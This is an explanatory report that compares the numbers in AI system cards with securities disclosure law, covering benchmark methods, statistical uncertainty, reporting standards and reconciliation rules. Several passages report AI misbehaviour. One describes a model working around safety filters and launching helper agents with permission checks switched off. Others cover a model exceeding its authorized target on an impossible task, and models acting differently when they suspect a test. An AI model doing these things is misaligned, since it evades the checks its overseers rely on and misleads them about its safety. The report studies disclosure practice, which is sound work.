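# What securities disclosure law suggests for the numbers in AI system cards

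## What are system cards, and why compare them with company accounts?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains much of the same information under another name. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and runs most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though it also brought in outside testers.

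System cards are long. Anthropic's card has more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model uses software tools, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intended), the model's welfare, and capabilities. Developers also publish cards for smaller products and mid-cycle updates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists cards for image generators and addenda to earlier cards.

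Several groups rely on system cards. A business that wants a model to work on its code will look at the coding scores. Regulators have an interest because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both bear on how developers assess risk. Anthropic wrote the compliance framework behind some of its tests with both in mind. Market analysts read the cards too. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Patience (2026) assessed that model's prospects for the research firm Futurum and noted from its card that the model's reasoning had become harder for people to monitor. Researchers sometimes study the cards themselves. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a research centre compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they were.

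### Three kinds of number

Anthropic's system card of September 1, 2026 contains all three kinds of numerical claim relevant to this report. It describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

Capability scores measure how well the model does useful work. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic lists more than thirty benchmarks, on subjects from software engineering to organic chemistry, and reports that the new models beat their predecessors on most of them. It also reports that the new models match or exceed the earlier Fable 5, at roughly half the cost per task, on coding benchmarks where the model works through many steps by itself. Developers repeat such results in their advertising. The opening paragraph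 of the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Dangerous-capability results concern how much the model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks that test whether a model can plan, from start to finish, how to acquire a dangerous virus. The company treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, the model had to produce DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's lower level of concern starts at ten out of ten. Each of these scores means little without a baseline to compare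 it with, and Anthropic itself set the baselines for the first and third tests.

Safeguard results measure how well the protections hold and how the model behaves when it has room to misbehave. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks switched off. It puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). The number of cases depends on how many completions were monitored. Across a hundred million, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost ten thousand cases. OpenAI's launch page reports a test of whether a model facing an impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. The result was 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested without its production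 safeguards, and OpenAI does not say in that passage whether Astra's were on.

Developers then turn the danger results into a verdict. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. OpenAI uses named levels. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only the larger one High for AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, and the company responded by tightening the isolation of its development systems and strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's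 *Safety overview* for that model.

### Securities disclosure in outline

Companies that sell shares also publish figures about themselves that outsiders need to trust. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress began regulating those figures with the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The 1934 act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces both.

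Before selling shares to the public, a company must register the offering with the SEC by filing a detailed description of its business, finances and risks, unless an exemption applies. After that it has to keep reporting. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, describe the three main forms: an annual report (the 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Qs), and the 8-K, which a company files within four business days of certain important events. At the time, the Trump administration was pushing to move companies away from quarterly reports.

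The financial statements in these filings follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a common rulebook that sets, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rulebook, and the SEC recognizes it as authoritative. Under its Regulation S-X, the SEC presumes that statements that depart from GAAP are misleading, even if the company explains the departure in a footnote. Foreign companies may use international standards instead. An independent accounting firm must also audit the annual statements and give its opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under the accounting rules it follows.

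Securities law also has a general ban on misleading statements. The best-known version, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the rest misleading. As Strauss and colleagues note, private companies don't have to file periodic reports but are still subject to the antifraud rules, so an AI developer's duties depend partly on whether it has listed its shares.

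Under that rule, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, a test the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so a small chance of a ruinous loss can be material. If the same test were applied to system cards, a change of 0.01 on a virology quiz would probably not be material, but a danger rating that forces a developer to withhold its best product from most customers might well be.

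### Why the comparison is worth making

The reader of a system card is in much the same position as the reader of a company's accounts. In both cases, the party that gains from a figure produces it, chooses the method, and knows far more than the reader about how it was produced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as companies "checking their own homework" and observes that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. The paper proposes independent audits with access to confidential material. Many of its authors work at organizations that carry out outside assessments, so they have a stake in this remedy, but their description of the problem is hard to dispute.

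Anthropic's card shows how much discretion the developer has. The company tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range the company associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and because the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are reasonable, but the same company designed the tier, ran the test and decided afterwards that the result was inconclusive, and outsiders have little evidence beyond its word.

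A less obvious example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic updated to work with newer models' settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic disclosed this reversal, which readers could not have discovered on their own. It does not consider the differences meaningful, and is probably right.

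None of this is an accusation of bad faith. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and reported several unflattering results. But a candid developer and an evasive one could publish very similar tables. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Anthropic's next model, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly agrees with the company's decisions but asks what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold. He disagrees more sharply about AI research. One of Anthropic's tests for its AI research threshold is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz reports that the outside evaluator METR put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, the choice of method can decide the verdict, and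 Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic got it wrong.

Outside testers with real access do find weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests on several versions of that OpenAI model, including some unavailable to the public. With the external biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Every version with full production safeguards had always refused, so an ordinary customer could not have found the underlying weakness.

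### Incentives that pull in two directions

Developers want capability scores to look high and danger scores to look low. A high coding score brings in customers, but a high score on a weapons test may require the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, all of which cost money.

Both scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing time or extra training. More elicitation generally means a higher score. A developer that tuned its setup for a month for a coding benchmark and for an afternoon for a virology test would make its model look better at coding and less dangerous in virology, without publishing a false number. Refusals also make a model look less dangerous, because a model that declines to answer a weapons question appears not to know the answer. Anthropic guards against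 this by taking several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, although Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

In cybersecurity, a single score can be both a warning and an advertisement, because security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws. Anthropic reports ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, in the part of its card on cyber risk. OpenAI put its 100% on the same test in the opening paragraph of the GPT-6 Astra launch page, alongside the mathematics results. So a reader cannot infer from the heading above a number whether its publisher would prefer it to be high or low.

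### Where the comparison strains

Company accounts report revenue, wages and debt in dollars, so a reader can add them up. The biology section of Anthropic's card uses several different scales, including scores between 0 and 1, a count of pathogens out of ten, and experts' ratings of the model's help from 0 to 4. Experts' ratings can also differ widely. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

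GAAP also rests on decades of settled practice. It leaves many estimates to companies' judgment, such as how long a machine will last or how many loans will go bad, but it limits their choices and requires them to explain any changes. Benchmarks have no equivalent, and developers differ in how they run even familiar ones such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. When Anthropic compares its scores with a competitor's, it generally takes the competitor's figures from the competitor's own publications or from public leaderboards.

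The tests also change. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra saturated three benchmarks, which leaves later models almost no room to show improvement on them. Many of the tests on Anthropic's list are revised versions of earlier ones, such as OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and CritPT-Corrected. The models change just as fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on November 9, ten weeks after the September card, which is less than one financial quarter. Comparing system cards from year to year can be harder than comparing a company's annual revenue, because last year's test may no longer be reported.

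Securities law has also had a mixed record with AI itself. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, mostly in boilerplate terms. They also reviewed 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that almost all concerned commercial ventures such as licensing deals. They think the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which sets a specific trigger and a deadline, has made disclosures more timely and easier to compare. This contrast suggests that precise rules about what to report and how are more useful to borrow than a general duty to mention risks.

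The deepest difference is in whom the rules protect. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would have AI companies disclose what affects their operations, customers and earnings rather than report on capability thresholds. That makes sense for investors, but the people harmed by a bad safety number may own no shares. Lawsuits can shift some of their losses to the company, which gives investors a reason to care. But shareholders can lose only what they put in, so lawsuits cannot do this for a catastrophe larger than the company's entire worth. A materiality test for system cards would therefore need to be based on what matters to someone other than the reasonable investor, perhaps a hospital choosing a model or an official deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

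## How do reporting choices change the numbers in system cards?

A developer can move a benchmark score by several points without changing the model. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that soon became a standard part of model launches. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. It gets credit only if the new code passes every hidden test.

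OpenAI built the benchmark by having software engineers check 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three engineers per task, and keeping 500 that seemed fair. It also had a safety purpose in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes unaided software work as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities.

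### The same benchmark under different methods

Developers never agreed on how to run it.

| Release | Tasks | How the developer ran the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini onward | 477 | One attempt per task, averaged over 4 trials |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4, averaged over 5 trials |
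| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command-line, file and submission tools, averaged over 10 trials |

Anthropic changed some part of its reporting in nearly every release. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 put several models' scores in one table, but only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from the same method.

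OpenAI and Anthropic both explained that they had left out tasks that did not work on their own infrastructure. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 477 tasks OpenAI kept. Its score on the full benchmark would be about 76% if it failed all 23 of the missing tasks, and about 81% if it solved them all. The full score probably lies well inside that range, but developers were competing over leads much smaller than five points.

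The harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions through which a model attempts the tasks, can matter more. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. In a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4%, but GPT-5.5 used Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding program. It is reasonable to let each model use its own harness, because developers train models to work with particular tools and many customers will use the same ones. A neutral harness could therefore understate what a customer gets. But when harnesses differ, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better harness.

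The same model can also get different, equally accurate scores depending on how many attempts it gets at each task and how those attempts are counted. A model that always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time would score 80% on average with one attempt per task. With five attempts, it would score 89% if one success is enough to count a task as solved, and 71% if all five attempts must succeed.

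A developer that allows several attempts but submits only one answer also needs a way to choose among them. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported 63.7% on its 489 tasks with the plain method and 70.3% with a method that made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests, and had a scoring model pick from the rest. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, OpenAI took a majority vote among 64 answers for o1 and among 8 for o3. By GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have dropped the voting and added tools, and it warned readers in a footnote not to compare results with and without tools.

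Reasoning effort, roughly how long a model works on a problem before it answers, is a setting that the tester controls. Anthropic switched reasoning on between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so any gain between those two scores combines the effects of a newer model and more thinking. More thinking also costs more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scored 65 on the firm's index of general ability at the maximum setting, where it used 275 million output tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce), against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. The average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same score. The highest setting isn't always the best, however. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine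 business, at the "high" setting rather than "max".

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking based on the same model answers. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer coding benchmark, has a basic score for code that works and a "tasteful" score that also counts design and quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led on the tasteful score, with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%. GPT-5.5 led on the basic score, with 56.8% to Fable 5's 46.5%. The headline named Fable 5 as the leader, but a writer at OpenAI could have used the basic score to name GPT-5.5 instead.

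Readers can't always tell which model a score describes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but R&D World's table lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 at 84.3%. When a safety filter stops Fable 5 partway through a task, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. According to Digital Applied (2026), this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, so its score measures the combined performance of two models and a filter. This is reasonable to measure because customers buy that combination, but it is different from what the Mythos 5 score measures.

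Outside testers often work on an unfinished version. On September 23, almost seven weeks before the model came out, METR (2026) wrote the observations that appear in the Mythos 5.2 card. It tested a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later report. If Anthropic kept training the model after that date, METR's results could understate what the released version can do.

Finally, the developer decides which results to publish. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, while the model's public card lists a little over thirty capability benchmarks. Many of the others may be internal, redundant or uninteresting, but a reader of the card can't check that.

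Most of these changes have innocent explanations. A technical fault can spoil some of the planned runs shortly before a launch, and reporting fewer trials is much quicker than starting again. Developers also revise old tests that have become too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it "harder and more realistic". The change probably made the test better, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the developer reruns its old models or publishes a schedule that reconciles the two figures.

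### How much of a lead is chance?

Even if two developers used identical methods, their scores would contain some luck. The 500 tasks are a sample of all the coding problems a benchmark could contain, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score p (as a fraction) on n tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

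A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the score, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose one model scores 82% and another 80%. Both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of their difference is about 2.5 points. Two equally capable models would show a gap of two points or more about four times in ten, so a two-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. The lead would have to be about five points to be statistically significant by the usual test. In the six months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, only just more than that threshold.

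The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they aren't. They come from only 12 projects, and a model that does well on some of a project's tasks will tend to do well on its others. If the tasks were spread evenly over the projects and results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would grow from 1.8 points to about 3.1.

Two models usually attempt the same tasks, however, which reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and only the tasks on which the models disagree show which is better. If the leader solves 30 tasks that its rival fails, and fails 20 that the rival solves, its lead is again two points, but the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4. The lead is still inconclusive, though less so. To do this calculation, a reader needs to know which tasks each model solved, which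 an average doesn't show.

Extra trials have a limited benefit because they reduce the luck in each attempt but don't change the choice of tasks. For the imaginary model with the 70-20-10 split, averaging over five trials would lower the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.55, and 25 trials would lower it only to 1.50. So Anthropic's moves between 5 and 25 trials probably mattered much less than its decision to switch on reasoning. Averaging over more trials favors the model only if the developer looks at the results before deciding when to stop.

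Some testers print the uncertainty next to the score. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 scores 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on a software benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scores 45.3%. That lead is far too big to be chance. The next three models, at 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, are effectively tied. They also ran at three different effort settings ("high", "max" and "xHigh"), so even a clear gap among them would have been hard to interpret.

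An average can hide how often a model fails at something it usually gets right. Suppose a model always answers 90% of the questions on an easy test correctly, and answers each of the rest correctly 70% of the time. It scores 97% with one try per question, but only about 92% if it must answer each question correctly five times in a row. With 500 questions, the standard error of the 97% is about 0.8 points, so a reader could not infer the lower figure from the margin of error.

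The figure that matters depends on how the model is used. A hospital that wants a model to read charts needs it to be right every time. An attacker who wants to misuse a dangerous capability, and who can try repeatedly and recognize a correct answer, needs only one success. A single-try average therefore overstates the model's reliability for the hospital and understates the risk from the attacker.

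### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Standard errors don't measure the quality of the tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For example, a model could pass one task only if it happened to name a new function "get_annotation", because the tests checked for that name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

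The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. But that is still 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. The tasks come from public code that many developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns, and all three reproduced some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks are worth about six points, as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. This shows that memory could produce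 a rise of that size, though it doesn't prove that this rise came from memory.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with openly available models. That is possible, but OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models and published examples from them.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which also counts against a purely strategic reading. The best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Automated review had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. Some had tests that were too strict, as before, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix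 could pass. A score can therefore be too low or too high, and the reader has no simple way to correct it.

### What developers now disclose about method

Anthropic's recent cards describe a default testing method. Digital Applied reports that scores in the Fable 5 card are averages over five trials at maximum effort with default sampling, unless the card notes otherwise. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's models with one another fairly well. But Anthropic doesn't rerun the tests on competitors' models, so differences between its scores and GPT-5.5's may partly reflect how OpenAI ran the tests.

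OpenAI has often published benchmark results without saying how many trials it ran or how it ran the test, but it does revise its cards. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publication the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Both points affect how far readers can rely on the results, and anyone who read the card before the revision missed them. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 but has published a separate document on method with later releases.

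The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards*, in which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. For benchmarks in which a model works through many steps on its own, the records never included the plan for the test or its limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider's record contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developer's contained none.

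These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold. The database draws on leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may lack settings that developers disclosed in system card footnotes. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organization, 94 differed by more than 5%, but Reuel and colleagues did not allow for chance, which alone can produce a gap that large on a small benchmark. Their data give stronger evidence that readers can seldom compare results from different sources, since 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party.

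### A reporting standard for safety numbers

For tests of dangerous capabilities there is already a detailed proposal for what a developer should disclose. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They fall into six categories:

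- the threat a test relates to, and the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability
- how the developer built and graded the test
- elicitation, including the exact model version and the safeguards that were on
- the model's results, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- a human baseline or some other point of comparison
- how the developer got from the results to its conclusion about risk

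STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a poor test, although a reader would then have a good chance of noticing. If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the study measures how closely they meet a new standard, not whether the companies broke a rule. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met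 each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements together and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (for example, a test has either human or automatic graders), so at most 23 can apply to a benchmark. At least one report met 16 of the 23 in part or in full, and eight in full. Results for individual benchmarks were much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

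One of the study's examples shows how the choice of test format can hide a change in risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later tested both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed its advice. But a reader in April 2025 would have concluded that the danger had not grown, when the easier format may have missed an increase.

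Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Rules on investment performance address this kind of missing comparison. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of that test.

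Reed and colleagues consider why developers might leave out sample questions and full descriptions of elicitation. A sample question could reveal something sensitive or leak into training data, and a full description of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. They answer that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, that a single question reveals very little, and that an outside body can check the rest. These answers seem right for sample questions. Elicitation is a harder case because the methods that draw the best performance from a model are commercially valuable, and an outsider's assurance that the methods were adequate doesn't let anyone else repeat the test.

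Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they didn't measure this. Anthropic's 2026 cards are clearer on several of STREAM's points. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed the change of version that reversed two models' order on the virology test. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it states that it tested the model as an autonomous agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and that it used a variant with reduced safety training to test influence campaigns. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol was less clear about safeguards, because it mentioned the missing safeguards only for Sol.

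The most important gap from 2025 remains, at least in biology. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on demanding research tasks. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are far more informative than a multiple-choice score. But the time estimate nearly doubled and Anthropic's verdict stayed the same, which prompted Mowshowitz's question about the threshold.

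In tests of its behavior, a model may also realize that it is being tested, a problem that STREAM, which focuses on chemistry and biology, doesn't cover. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavior tests. It found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped something the model did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company for reporting the figure but objects that it offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results overstate its safety, and readers can't work out from the 43% figure by how much.

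## What would a reconciliation rule require of benchmark scores?

Public companies often publish their own profit figure next to the official one. A retailer might report an "adjusted" profit that leaves out the cost of closing stores, on the grounds that it doesn't close stores every year. US securities law calls this a non-GAAP measure, because it adds amounts to, or removes them from, the nearest figure under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A company may use such a measure, but it must also publish the nearest GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a schedule that shows item by item how the company got from one figure to the other.

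A developer that uses its own harness to test its model on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks has made adjustments too. A reconciliation rule would require it to publish the unadjusted score and the size of each adjustment. Benchmarks have no equivalent of GAAP, so the unadjusted score would have to be a common-protocol score, meaning a result obtained under one published procedure that every developer uses. I assume for now that such a score exists.

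### Where the two rules apply

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ordered the SEC to regulate non-GAAP measures. The SEC had by then worried about improper use of these measures for 30 years, according to *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003), its release adopting the rules. The rules took effect on March 28, 2003.

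Regulation G is the broader of the two main rules. It applies whenever a company that files regular reports with the SEC, or someone acting for it, publicly discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the company must present the most directly comparable GAAP figure and reconcile the two, with numbers for any past period. If an executive mentions adjusted profit on a conference call, the company can post the reconciliation on its website and tell listeners where to find it. Regulation G also forbids any non-GAAP measure that is misleading when read together with the information around it.

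Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the contents of filings, applies to the filings themselves and requires more. According to Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*, the company must give the GAAP figure "equal or greater prominence" and state why management believes its own measure is useful to investors. It must not give that measure a title readers could confuse with a GAAP title. It also can't remove a cost from a performance measure as "non-recurring" if it had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two.

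Earnings releases fall in between. The SEC first proposed that companies file them, but companies and their advisers objected that the added liability would lead companies to publish less. The SEC instead had companies "furnish" the releases, which carries less liability, and applied only part of Item 10(e) to them.

| Requirement | Any public statement | Earnings release | SEC filing |
|---|---|---|---|
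| Nearest GAAP figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal or greater prominence for the GAAP figure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Management's reasons for using the measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Item 10(e)'s specific prohibitions | No | No | Yes |

A system card is a bit like a securities filing, and a new model's launch page is a bit like an earnings release. Far more people probably read the launch page than a 200-page card, so a rule that covered only the card would miss the numbers most customers see. Regulation G avoids this problem because the duty to reconcile applies wherever the company publishes the number. Its allowance for conference calls would also suit a developer that announces a score in a short social media post, since the post could link to the reconciliation schedule.

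Neither rule covers benchmark scores today. Both apply to measures of a company's financial performance, financial position or cash flows, and both exclude operating statistics such as the number of subscribers. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that the SEC had declared its share registration effective. The company must now reconcile its adjusted profits, but these rules impose no similar duty for its coding scores.

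### The reconciliation in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful example because the same company publishes both kinds of number. Item 10(e) applies to registration statements, so it covered the prospectus before anyone could buy a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from an amended version that the company had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter but an adjusted operating margin of 15%. An operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue.

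Two adjustments explain the gap. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), Anthropic left out $1.07 billion in stock-based pay and $1.96 billion in non-cash charitable contributions. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives revenue of $16.956 billion from the same prospectus. The following schedule combines these figures.

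| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP operating loss | −0.57 | −3.3% |
| Add back stock-based pay | +1.07 | +6.3% |
| Add back non-cash charitable contributions | +1.96 | +11.6% |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.46 | 14.5% |

The results round to the margins of minus 3% and 15% that EconoTimes and Sacra both report.

A reader who disagrees with one of the adjustments can undo it without further information from Anthropic. Stock-based pay, for instance, looks like an ordinary cost of employing people. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic still had $32.3 billion of it to record as an expense at the end of September, so the charge will recur. A reader who puts it back in but accepts the adjustment for donations gets a margin of about 8%. One who accepts the adjustment for stock but not the one for donations gets 3%.

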